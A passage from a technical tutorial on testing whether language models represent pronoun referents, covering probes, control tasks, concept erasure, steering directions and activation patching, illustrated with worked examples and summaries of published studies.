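The same-form rule ignores most of this, so it can't connect "she" with "her" or with "Yeping Wang". A rule that combined gender, number and recency would presumably score higher and leave a smaller gap. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) compared BERT's attention heads with such a rule. The rule chose the nearest earlier mention with the same wording or, failing that, the same main noun or, failing that, the same number, gender and person. The best attention head beat simple word matching by more than 10 points but only came close to this fuller rule.

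### Distractors and whole documents

If the transformer kept track of entities, pronouns for other people shouldn't confuse the probe much. Sorodoc and colleagues tested this by sorting the items by the other pronouns in the window. They compared the probe with a random choice among the window's pronouns:

| Pronouns for another entity in the window | Share of items | Transformer probe | Random pronoun |
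|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 81.8% | 100% |
| At least one | 74.1% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| One of the same number | 37.2% | 65.3% | 26.6% |
| The very same pronoun | 10.3% | 49.1% | 20.3% |
| One of the same gender | 4.8% | 48.6% | 15.7% |

The items most like the Paul and George example are those with a competing pronoun of the same gender, and the probe's accuracy on them was 33 percentage points lower than on items with no competing pronoun. The probe still did much better than random choice, but a rule that always picked the nearest matching pronoun might have done about as well. These items are rare, presumably because writers avoid confusing their readers.

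The second experiment took pairs of pronouns from anywhere in a document, so that the probe couldn't rely on finding an antecedent nearby. A new probe, this time purely linear, transformed each pronoun's activation into 400 numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two results measured how similar they were. Training used a pair x, y that corefers and a pair x′, y′ that doesn't:

L = 1 − cos(oₓ, oᵧ) + cos(oₓ′, oᵧ′)

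This raises the similarity for the first pair and lowers it for the second. Among pairs with the same pronoun at the same distance, those that coreferred were more similar on average than those that didn't. The trained probe separated these two groups much better in the transformer than in the LSTM.

The result disappeared when the researchers stopped controlling for distance. They measured how well the pronouns grouped by entity with a silhouette score:

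s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is a pronoun's average distance in the probe's space from other mentions of the same entity, and b is its average distance from mentions of the closest other entity. A score of 1 means perfect grouping, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.25 as no evidence of grouping. The transformer scored 0.03 overall and 0.01 in documents where two entities shared a pronoun. Its representations of two mentions of different men close together in the text were more similar than those of two mentions of the same man far apart.

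Sorodoc and colleagues concluded that the models were much better at grammatical constraints than at reference, but had learned traces of referential information, where the researchers had expected none. They suggest that these traces arise because what a text says about one person tends to be coherent, so mentions of that person appear in similar contexts. This explanation points to a remaining shortcut for the probe, since two uses of "she" in sentences about studying may have similar activations because they share a topic, whether or not the model represents them as referring to the same woman.

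### Checking against rules and plain word vectors

If a rule such as "choose the nearest name" scores as well as the probe, a shortcut could explain the probe's accuracy. Even if the probe scores higher overall, failing only on sentences where the rule gives the wrong answer suggests that it depends on the same clue.

Another check is to train the same probe on the input embeddings, the context-free word vectors that enter the model's first layer. If this probe does as well as the original, the words alone can account for the original's score, so that score is not evidence that the model computed the referent from context.

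Loáiciga, Beyer and Schlangen (2022), in *New or Old?*, ran a version of this check with TransformerXL. Their probe decided whether a noun or pronoun introduced a new entity or referred to one already mentioned, and it was right 87% of the time. The same probes on static word vectors, which ignore context, scored 73% to 76%, so context added at least 11 points. A rule that counted pronouns and phrases starting with "the" as old scored 65%, and calling everything new scored 58%. When the probes got the whole phrase instead of its main noun, the best word-vector score rose to 82% and TransformerXL's advantage shrank to 5 points, probably because the vectors then distinguish "a gene" from "the gene". The task also didn't require identifying whom "she" refers to, only whether that person had been mentioned earlier.

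For Paul and George, the outcome of this check depends on which token the probe reads. The blank has the same input embedding in both sentences, so a probe on it can only score 50%. At the cue, the embeddings differ, so a probe could learn to label "successful" as "caller" and "available" as "person called". If the probe also scored well on cue words it had never seen, the cue word's embedding alone would be enough to predict the referent.

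Some researchers use random vectors instead, as in *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026). This shows how much a probe can achieve just because it has many numbers to work with. A tougher comparison is a network with the same kind of structure as the trained model but random parameters. It has learned nothing about language, but it still mixes information from different words, perhaps in ways that let a linear probe solve a problem like the one with Sally and Mary. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe could identify parts of speech from such a network with 96.3% accuracy. ELMo's two layers gave 97.2% and 96.6%, so on this measure alone ELMo's training seemed to have made almost no difference.

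### Control tasks with random labels

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For each real task, they made a control task with the same set of answers, but randomly assigned each word one answer that it keeps wherever it appears. In the part-of-speech version, which has 45 tags, "dog" might always be tagged as a verb. No language model could have learned these random tags from text, so the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

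Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The results for ELMo's first layer were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe learned the meaningless tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since the probe could have memorised a tag for most words. Reducing the probe's intermediate step from 1,000 numbers to 10 made memorising harder and barely lowered accuracy on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining a probe at the time, didn't reliably help.

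The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 compared with 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer because a probe can recognise individual words more easily there. A researcher who finds that one layer is best for reading the referent should check whether easier word recognition explains the result.

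*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) still uses this recipe, but the recipe needs adapting for pronouns. Under the original rule, every "he" would get the same random label, which a probe would learn at once. Researchers could instead assign the random labels by verb, so that "frightened" and "applauded" are always labelled "first candidate" and "feared" is always labelled "second". If a probe learns these labels as easily as the real ones, it may be memorising which answer goes with which verb.

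*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the reasoning behind control tasks. If a probe's score on random labels depended only on the probe, it would be the same for any activations. In practice, the score also depends on how easily the probe can recognise the words. The linear probe's results on ELMo also show this, with 71.2% of the random tags correct from the first layer and about 65% from the second. A difference in selectivity can therefore come from the activations as well as the probe, so selectivity is only a rough measure.

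Control tasks can detect a probe that memorises, but they can't detect one that relies on a shortcut in the sentences. If the right referent is always the candidate whose gender matches the pronoun, a probe that reads gender from the activations will be accurate and highly selective without reading the referent.

### Candidates of the same gender

Researchers can close that gap by giving both candidates the same gender and number. If the probe's accuracy then falls to chance, the probe was relying on agreement. Davis and van Schijndel used this comparison to study implicit-causality verbs such as "frightened" and "feared", which suggest who caused the event. People usually continue "Gary scared Anna because" with something about Gary, and "Gary feared Anna because" with something about Anna (*HLB*, 2024).

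The sentences used 246 verbs from an experiment in which people had continued sentences of this kind. Each verb had a score from 100, if every continuation was about the subject, to −100, if every one was about the object. "Amused" scored 67 and "applauded" −84. Combining the verbs with 14 pairs of nouns, such as "king" and "queen", gave 6,888 sentences with candidates of different genders and 6,888 with candidates of the same gender. The models were 25 LSTMs, TransformerXL, and GPT-2 XL, which is a larger transformer trained on much more text.

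For candidates of different genders, they measured how surprising each model found the pronoun:

surprisal = −log p(pronoun | preceding words)

GPT-2 XL showed the same pattern as people. It gave a higher probability to pronouns referring to the subject after verbs like "amused", and to pronouns referring to the object after verbs like "applauded". TransformerXL showed the effect only for subjects, and the LSTMs showed no convincing effect.

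This measure can't work when both candidates are female, so Davis and van Schijndel compared activations for those sentences. In "The mother amused the girl because she", for example, they calculated the correlation between the activations of "she" and those of each noun at each layer. They didn't train a probe, so there was no risk of a probe learning the task itself, but raw similarity reflects many things besides reference. In GPT-2 XL, "she" was slightly more similar to the subject after verbs that favour subjects, from layer 15 to layer 47, but there was no corresponding effect for objects. TransformerXL had a small effect for objects only, in layers 12 to 18, and the LSTMs had no effect for either.

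Davis and van Schijndel concluded that models could make full use of the verb only when the candidates differed in gender. The evidence is indirect, since they measured predictions in one case and similarity between activations in the other. A trained probe might find a stronger signal than raw similarity shows. Still, the results show that success with "Sally feared Bob" doesn't guarantee success with "Sally feared Mary".

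Newer models still handle these verbs inconsistently. Lam and colleagues found that every model they tested showed the effect for at least one wording of the question, but its strength varied with model and wording.

The same experiments also found information in the activations that had no visible effect on the output, though it concerned relative clauses rather than pronouns. "Scolded" makes people expect a reason, so they are readier for "was", which agrees with "chef", after "Anna scolded the chef of the aristocrats who" than after "Anna studied with the chef of the aristocrats who". In both transformers, verbs like "scolded" made the activation of "who" more similar to that of the first noun, "chef". But the statistical tests found no effect of these verbs on the models' predictions of the next verb's form. The models mostly gave higher probability to the form that agreed with the nearer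 noun, "aristocrats".

Davis and van Schijndel suggest, as one possible explanation, that the models hadn't learned how to attach such clauses at all, so the information about the verb couldn't affect the attachment. The null result also doesn't fully hold for GPT-2 XL, which preferred the first noun in 23% of sentences with verbs like "scolded" and 9% of those without.

### Testing on new kinds of sentences

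Test sentences should differ from a probe's training sentences by more than a few words. At a minimum, related material should stay on the same side of the split between training and test data. Bogdan and Lindsey kept all activations from one text on the same side, because characters in the same text share a context that could inflate the score. Both sentences of a minimal pair, and any versions with synonyms, should also stay together. A probe trained on "Joe paid the detective because he has received the report" has an unfair advantage when tested on the same sentence with "obtained" in place of "received".

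Holding out verbs and cues from training is a stronger test. If a probe trained on "frightened" and "feared" fails on "amused" and "applauded", it probably memorised the two training verbs.

Researchers can go further and hold out a whole type of sentence from training. Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers, in *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*, discuss sentences such as "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment". Readers overwhelmingly take "she" to be Sally, because Sally is the one who would know, though describing the second person differently can change this. Gender can't identify the referent, since both candidates are female, and the usual preference for subjects would wrongly select Mary. If a probe trained on sentences about phone calls and payments could also read the referent here, it probably wouldn't be relying on a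 shortcut specific to its training sentences. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might misread the new sentences or represent their referents differently, so researchers would need to check the model's answers first.

It also helps to include sentences in which each shortcut gives a different answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) does this by introducing a technician as "they" and then a customer as "she". The technician's next pronoun should be "they", but a model that repeats the most recent pronoun would answer "she", and one that relies on the job's stereotype would answer "he". A wrong answer therefore indicates which shortcut the model used.

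### Probes of newer models

Recent studies of pronouns often intervene on the model without training a probe first, as Trinley and colleagues and Dang and colleagues did. Probes of recent models tend to read something related to coreference rather than coreference itself. For example, *ToMMeR* (2025) describes a small probe that finds the words making up each mention of an entity. It compares pairs of tokens with dot products, much as Sorodoc and colleagues did, but it doesn't determine which mentions refer to the same entity.

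Bogdan and Lindsey trained probes on Qwen3-32B, a model with about 200 times as many parameters as TransformerXL. They wrote 10,000 texts, each with four sentences about each of eight characters. A character's sentences hint at one of 15 traits without naming it. For example, George, who is calm, watches raindrops and collects smooth stones. The probe identified a character's trait almost perfectly from the model's activations at the full stops in that character's own description.

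The descriptions refer to George as "they", but the probe could have detected calmness from the raindrops and stones, whoever "they" were. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model had connected the pronoun to George. To show that it reads the referent, the probe would have to predict something the current sentence doesn't reveal, such as a fact about George from an earlier paragraph.

A more elaborate version of the probe could also read the previous character's trait while the text was describing the next one. The model used this information to work out who came after whom, but not to answer questions like "Is anyone in the story tall?", even though a probe could read the answer from the same activations. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes earlier work that tested whether a model relies on such information, by removing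 the directions a probe found and measuring how much the model's performance changed.

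## Erasing or shifting what the probe reads

Researchers can also use a linear probe that predicts the referent well to test whether the model uses what the probe reads. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, and its prediction depends only on how far an activation lies along that direction. Researchers can change this position mid-run, let the remaining layers finish, and see whether "Paul" or "George" becomes more likely.

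### Three edits along one direction

Let h be an activation and w the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The dot product w·h is the position of h along w. Suppose the probe outputs "Paul" when this position is positive and "George" when it is negative. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the position is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the probe outputs "Paul".

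| Edit | Formula | New activation | Position along w |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | (2, 1) | 2 |
| Erase | h − (w·h)w | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Flip | h − 2(w·h)w | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 |
| Add −3w | h − 3w | (0.2, −1.4) | −1 |

Erasing removes the part of h that lies along w, so the probe can no longer distinguish Paul from George. Flipping subtracts that part twice, which puts the activation as far on George's side as it was on Paul's. Adding a multiple of w, which researchers usually call steering, moves every activation by the same amount. Here adding −3w is enough to move h across the boundary, but it would move an activation at position 4 only to 1, still on Paul's side.

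If the Paul sentences lie around position 5 and the George sentences around 3, the neutral boundary is at the midpoint, 4. Moving an activation to 0 would put it well beyond the George sentences, so researchers need to measure positions from 4 instead.

All three edits change only the component along w, but this may still affect properties other than the referent. If the model stores the grammatical subject partly along w, an edit to the referent also alters the representation of the subject.

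### What should happen to "Paul" and "George"

Researchers should decide before an edit which changes in the model's predictions would count as evidence. A convenient measure is Paul's share of the probability that goes to the two names:

share = P(Paul) / (P(Paul) + P(George))

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) uses a ratio of this kind to measure which of two sentence structures a model prefers. An edit counts as successful there only if it raises the ratio when aimed at one structure and lowers it when aimed at the other. The same rule would exclude an edit that always favours "George", regardless of which referent researchers aim for.

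Suppose the share is 0.75 when Paul "wasn't successful", 0.33 when George "wasn't available", and 0.55 when the last word is hidden. The last figure is the model's default preference, its choice between the names when it has no cue. If w carries the referent, the edits should have these effects:

| Edit | "successful" sentence | "available" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Erase | towards 0.55 | towards 0.55 |
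| Flip | towards 0.33 | towards 0.75 |
| Same-sized edit in a random direction | about 0.75 | about 0.33 |

Erasing should move the share towards the default rather than one half, because a model without the cue may still favour subjects or common names. A larger edit along w should have a larger effect. The two names' combined probability and predictions unrelated to the call should hardly change.

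The random-direction control shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activation at all, so it has to move the activation as far as the edit along the probe's direction does. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so erasing or flipping along it changes the activation very little and makes the comparison too easy. A wrong-layer control applies the edit in a layer where the model shouldn't be using the referent, or applies a direction learned in one layer to a distant one. Neighbouring layers make poor controls because the residual stream carries much of the same information through both.

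Even a shift that meets all these expectations can be trivial. A model scores each name by taking the dot product of its final activation and a learned vector for that name. Adding George's vector to the activation and subtracting Paul's will therefore favour "George" in any sentence, including one with no pronoun. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, used this principle to build an edit that needs no probe. On tests of grammar, it changed the intended property and left others unchanged more reliably than probe-based edits did. It is a good way to control a model, but it can't show that the model had represented a referent. A probe trained on sentences that always use the same two names might find much the same direction. To guard against this, researchers can train the probe on many names, with the labels "first candidate" and "second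 candidate", and then edit sentences with new names.

### From removing gender to flipping grammar

Erasure began as an attempt to make word vectors less biased. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tried to remove gender from the vectors and found that erasing one direction wasn't enough, because a new probe could usually find another. Their method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, erases its direction, and repeats this on what remains until no linear probe does better than guessing. After 35 rounds, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small non-linear probe still scored 85.0%, so most of the information remained in a form that a linear probe couldn't read.

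Repeated erasure also removes more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that erasing only one direction, the difference between the two groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear probes about as well as repeated erasure did and disturbed the other relations between words less.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test which properties a model uses. They erased grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word. With the words visible, BERT was right 94% of the time before erasure. Erasing part of speech, which meant removing 264 directions, lowered this to 62%, while removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 90%. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, erasing part of speech lowered its accuracy on pronouns from 70% to 33%. This result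 concerns BERT's ability to predict that a pronoun belongs in the slot, which is much simpler than identifying whom the pronoun refers to.

Probes could also detect with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, yet erasing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had no clear relation to the damage from erasure. The random control is necessary because removing many dimensions can do damage regardless of what they encode. To erase each word's grammatical role, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell to 7%, but removing as many random directions lowered it to 12%.

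Erasure can show that a model needs some information, but not that it uses the information correctly. To test for correct use, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) introduced flipping, which they called AlterRep, in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They used sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where the blank should be "is" because it belongs with "skater". A model that treated the blank as part of the clause about the officers would prefer "are". The researchers found eight directions that distinguished words inside such clauses from words outside them, and pushed BERT's activation at the blank to one side or the other.

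Pushing it to the inside raised the probability of the wrong verb, initially about 8%, by up to 14 percentage points. Pushing it to the outside lowered that probability by at most 2 points, probably because it was already so low. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points. The edits had no significant effect where none was expected, such as in sentences without a clause or with two plural nouns. Ten random sets of directions produced only small changes that didn't fit the predictions.

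The expected effects appeared only in layers 5 to 8 of BERT's 12, although probes could detect the clause boundary with over 90% accuracy in every layer. Directions learned from one type of clause also worked on other types, but less well. A similar test for pronouns would be to learn w from sentences about phone calls, then use it to edit the model's representations of sentences about detectives and clients.

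### Completeness and selectivity

Both methods assume that an edit does what its formula promises. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, checked this with validation probes, which they trained on different sentences from the probes behind the edits. Completeness measures how fully an edit changes the property it targets. For a flip from Paul to George, it would be the probability that the validation probe now gives to George. For an erasure, the validation probe should be undecided, so with two candidates

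completeness = 1 − 2 × |P(Paul) − 0.5|

If the validation probe still gives Paul a probability of 0.8 after an erasure, completeness is only 0.4. Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the validation probe's predictions of other properties, such as which name is the subject. This is different from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

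Canby and colleagues tested six methods on BERT, with sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the number of "boy", and the property to leave alone was the number of "keys". These are the best results for three of the methods in the last layer:

| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Erasing (iterative nullspace projection) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
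| Non-linear edit | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The non-linear edit changes every number in the activation slightly, in whichever direction moves a non-linear probe towards the new answer. This edit was the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and flipping was in layers 10 to 12. Reliable edits also tended to have more effect on BERT's behaviour. Flipping at the last layer made BERT choose the wrong verb form almost every time, though it had chosen the right one in 98.6% of sentences before the edit.

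Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure scored badly because it produces activations that match no possible sentence. Flipping the number of "boy" corresponds to "boys", but removing its number doesn't correspond to any English noun. Erasure may work better for pronouns, since hiding the cue gives a real sentence in which "he" could be either man. Researchers could compare the erased activations with those from that sentence.

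Like any probe, however, a validation probe may miss information that the model uses or find information that it ignores. An edit can also change a model's output while leaving the old value encoded in its activations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes edits that changed the gender that Llama 2 was about to express. Three existing methods made the model favour words of the new gender in 81% to 93% of cases, but new probes trained on the edited activations recovered the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. The edits probably made the original gender easier to recover because they moved the two groups in opposite directions, which marked the group each activation came from. The paper's own non-linear method reduced recovery of the original gender to 63%, but it also reduced recovery of a person's profession from 56% to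 50%.

### Directions that read well but steer badly

The best direction for reading a property from a model's activations may differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose the average activations for Paul and George sentences differ by (1, 1), but the second number also varies with the topic, so its variance is 9 while the first number's is 1. The best linear probe divides each difference by the variance of that number, which gives (1, 0.11), so it gives the second number little weight. If the model uses both numbers equally, moving along the probe's direction changes mostly the first, while moving along the difference between the averages changes both.

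In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (November 2026) tested this with two properties, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and a range of directions running from the best probe to the difference between the averages. To compare the directions fairly, they set the strength of each edit so that all the edits changed predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

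In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was. For truthfulness, the best probe's direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between the averages did. For sentiment, the two directions were about equally effective.

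Researchers who flip a pronoun's referent along a probe's direction and see no effect should therefore also try the difference between the averages. This is easy to compute from minimal pairs, by subtracting each George activation from its Paul partner and averaging the results. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) did this with pairs of ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites. Adding the resulting direction changed models' judgments of ambiguity more for the ambiguous sentences than for the clear ones, though the effect was weak. With pronouns, the pairs need many different cues, or the average will mostly reflect the difference between words such as "successful" and "available".

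For some properties, none of the directions researchers have tried has the desired effect. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (May 2026), Liu studied medical exam questions that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy; always giving the more common answer would have scored 66.7%. None of 29 versions of targeted steering reliably improved the model's accuracy on 1,273 questions.

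The edits changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the versions that Liu examined in detail, but more of these changes did harm than good. Steering with the part of the signal common to all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the direction for the overthinking errors lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference (+0.3 points on average). Liu favors the explanation that the signal shares directions with the computation that produces correct answers, so an edit to one damages the other. The results fit equally well with the direction being a necessary part of that computation.

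Neither study concerns pronouns, and the medical one is harder in an important respect than a choice between two referents. Moving an activation away from "error" doesn't indicate which of the other answers is right, but if the candidates are Paul and George, moving it away from Paul leaves only George.

### When an edit changes nothing

If erasing or flipping w leaves "Paul" and "George" unchanged, the model may not use the information that the probe reads. But there are several other explanations, and researchers can test most of them.

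The model may store the referent in more than one place. If researchers erase it at the blank in layer 5, an attention head in layer 6 may copy it back from another token. They can check for this by training new probes on the later layers. Elazar and colleagues found that erased information often returns. When they erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Erasing the information at every token and in every later layer is a stricter test, but it also does more damage.

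Another possibility is that the model encodes the referent non-linearly. As in the example of Sally and Mary, it might combine the verb and the adjective only when it needs the referent. No single direction would then represent Sally, and flipping the activation along the best direction a linear probe can find may do nothing. A non-linear probe that still succeeds after the erasure, as with the 85.0% for gender, is a warning sign of this. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly note that a positive result with AlterRep shows that a feature affects the model, but a negative result is harder to interpret.

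The edit may also be at the wrong token. In a next-word model, for example, a "he" that comes before the cue can't carry information from it. In Liu's study, a probe at the end of the question scored 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, because the signal arose only as the model wrote its answer. An edit at the right token can also mislead if it is in the wrong layer. Erasing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm, but erasing it from the middle layers lowered accuracy somewhat when words were hidden, so BERT may have finished using the information before the last layer.

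Researchers should also confirm that their code works by trying it on a property that this kind of steering is known to change. Liu used the same procedure to steer a model's tendency to refuse requests, as earlier studies had done, and it had the expected effect. A pronoun study might change the representation of a subject from singular to plural and check that the model switches from "is" to "are". If that works but the referent edit still does nothing at several tokens and layers, it becomes more plausible that the model doesn't use that direction. Editing a subspace chosen for its effect on the output, rather than for what a probe can read from it, might still work.

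### When an edit is too large

A strong enough edit will change the prediction, but perhaps only because it produces activations that the model never has in normal use. AlterRep multiplies the flipped part by a strength α. At α = 1, the example above gives the mirror image, (−0.4, −2.2). At α = 4 it gives (−4, −7), which is 3.6 times as long as the original activation and four times as far from the boundary. The distortion in a real model is usually smaller, because w accounts for less of the activation. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 without disturbing their control sentences, but at α = 8 errors rose in those sentences too.

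The measure of success can hide this kind of damage. If an edit reduces "Paul" to a probability of 0.0001 and "George" to 0.0009, George has 90% of the two names' combined probability, but the model now gives nearly all its probability to other words. The combined probability, only 0.001 here, therefore matters too. Longer outputs can go wrong in similar ways. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a model strongly steered on an instruction about tense produced a series of statements about what "you" had long since stopped doing and didn't answer the question.

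Nikas and colleagues expressed the strength of each edit as a percentage of the average activation's length, from 0.1% to 200%, so that they could compare strengths across layers and models. Researchers studying pronouns could do the same and mark where unedited Paul and George sentences lie along w. If George's share rises steadily as the activation moves from the Paul range into the George range, the model probably uses that direction when it reads ordinary sentences. If George's share changes only when the activation is far beyond both ranges, the edit can force the output but provides little evidence about how the model normally chooses. Yamakoshi and colleagues didn't have to choose a strength because they took the replacement activation from the other sentence in the pair.

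## Swapping activations between two matched sentences

In an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, researchers run the model on both sentences of a minimal pair and copy an activation from one run into the other. The model itself computed the new activation, so researchers don't need to choose a direction or a strength. If that activation contains information the model uses to choose between Paul and George, the model's preference should shift towards the other man.

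### One swap, step by step

As before, A is the sentence with "successful", B is the one with "available", and both have a blank in place of "he". A swap has four steps:

1. Run the model on B and save its activations.
2. Run the model on A and record the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in the blank.
3. Run A again, but at one token and layer, such as the blank at layer 8, overwrite the activation with the one from the same place in B.
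4. Let the remaining layers finish and record the two probabilities again.

Suppose "Paul" has a probability of 0.06 before the swap and "George" 0.02. The odds for Paul are 0.06/0.02 = 3. After the swap, the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.05, so the odds are 0.4. The size of the effect is the odds ratio:

E = odds before / odds after = 3 / 0.4 = 7.5

An odds ratio of 1 means that the swap did not change the preference. A ratio above 1 means that the original activation favored the right name, and a ratio below 1 means that it favored the wrong one. On a natural logarithmic scale, a ratio of 1 becomes 0 and a ratio of 7.5 becomes 2.01.

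The swap also works in the other direction. Suppose the model gives George a probability of 0.08 and Paul 0.02 in B, so the odds for George are 4. If an activation from A lowers those odds to 0.8, the odds ratio is 5. Yamakoshi and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair. Here the average is 1.81 on the logarithmic scale, an odds ratio of about 6.1.

Comparing an effect with the effect of changing the cue itself helps show whether it is large. Before the first layer, the two sentences differ only in the cue's vector, so swapping that vector turns A into B. In this example, the odds for Paul would fall from 3 to 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, an odds ratio of 12, or 2.48 on the logarithmic scale. The swap at the blank in A produced 81% of that (2.01/2.48), so much of the information from the cue would already have reached the blank by layer 8.

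The two sentences must have the same number of tokens, or some activations would have no counterpart. Yamakoshi and colleagues reworded some cues slightly to make the lengths match. In 28 of their 200 pairs, a candidate consisted of several tokens, so they used several blanks and averaged the tokens' log probabilities.

The odds ratio still registers changes when the model is very confident. If Paul's share of the two names' probability falls from 99% to 90%, the difference is only 9 percentage points, but the odds fall from 99 to 9, a ratio of 11. Like Paul's share, the ratio ignores how probable the two names are overall, and Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that very improbable names can add noise. The ratio also doesn't show whether the model's answer changed. For example, odds that fall from 3 to 1.5 still favour "Paul".

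### Following the cue through ALBERT's layers

Yamakoshi and colleagues focused on the largest version of ALBERT, which did best of the models whose activations they could access. It has 12 layers, numbered here from 0 to 11, with 64 attention heads in each and activations of 4,096 numbers. Unusually, all its layers share the same parameters, so head 8 in layer 3 and head 8 in layer 9 apply the same computation to different activations.

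They swapped one token's activation at one layer at a time, and then averaged the effects for each kind of token. These are the results for the 58 pairs in their main analysis, when only the context cue determined the referent:

| Place of the swap | Effect on the choice of name |
|---|---|
| Cue | Very large in the early layers, weakening from about layer 9 |
| Blank | Significant from layer 6 |
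| Other words | Significant from layer 7 |
| Candidates | Significant from layer 9, and still larger than at the blank in layer 11 |

The large early effect at the cue is mainly a check that the procedure works, since swapping the cue's activation in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word. The later decline is more informative. By layer 9, attention heads have copied much of the relevant information to other tokens, so swapping the cue's activation has less effect.

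More surprisingly, swapping an activation at one of the candidate names changed the prediction more than swapping the one at the blank, even as late as layer 11. Much of the information that decides between Paul and George therefore seems to remain at the names until the last layer. ALBERT may mark George as the man whose availability is at issue and use this mark at the end to choose a name, rather than first recording at the blank that "he" is George. If so, a researcher who looked for the referent only at the blank would miss much of the process.

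The order of the earlier steps is less clear. In the statistical tests, an effect appeared at the blank one layer before it appeared at other words, but Yamakoshi and colleagues describe the effects at other words as coming first. The first significant layer is a rough guide to order, because the important words differ from sentence to sentence and averaging over all the "other words" can hide an early effect at a few of them. In one sentence about Paul's call, swaps had early effects at "tried to call" and at a comma. Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest the comma may serve as a neutral place for collecting information about a phrase. They found no consistent effects at full stops or at the special tokens that mark the start and end of the input.

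The largest RoBERTa gave similar results. Information moved from the cue to the blank in every model tested, and in the larger models only, it also moved to the candidates and other words.

### When grammar decides instead

The same swaps gave different results in the syntax-only sentences, where the choice between "has" and "have" is the only clue. From about layer 7, swaps at the blank had a much larger effect than swaps at the candidates or other words. The information seems to move almost directly from the verb to the blank. When a sentence contained both the grammatical clue and the context cue, swaps at the blank again had the largest effect from the same layer.

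This contrast is Yamakoshi and colleagues' main evidence that ALBERT doesn't use the same procedure for every pronoun. It seems to combine the context cue with other parts of the sentence first, but uses agreement more directly.

The verb in the syntax-only version comes right after the blank, while the context cue is usually further away. This difference in distance, rather than knowledge about calls or detectives, could also explain some of the difference in route. Researchers could test this by placing the context cue next to the blank, as in "Joe paid the detective because ___ received the report" and the same sentence with "delivered". If information still passed through other words, distance wouldn't explain the indirect route.

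### Why synonyms should have no effect

The synonym versions help check whether a swap changes the prediction simply because it disturbs the model. When "accessible" replaces "available", "he" still refers to George, so swapping the activations should leave the odds roughly unchanged. Yamakoshi and colleagues found no significant effects for synonyms in any layer, so the effects of the context cue probably don't come just from replacing one word with another.

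The control isn't perfect, because synonyms tend to have similar activations, so swapping "available" for "accessible" probably changes the activations less than swapping it for "successful". A stricter control would use two cues that have quite different meanings but point to the same referent, such as "wasn't available" and "wasn't awake". Researchers could then choose pairs whose activations differ about as much as those of the original cues.

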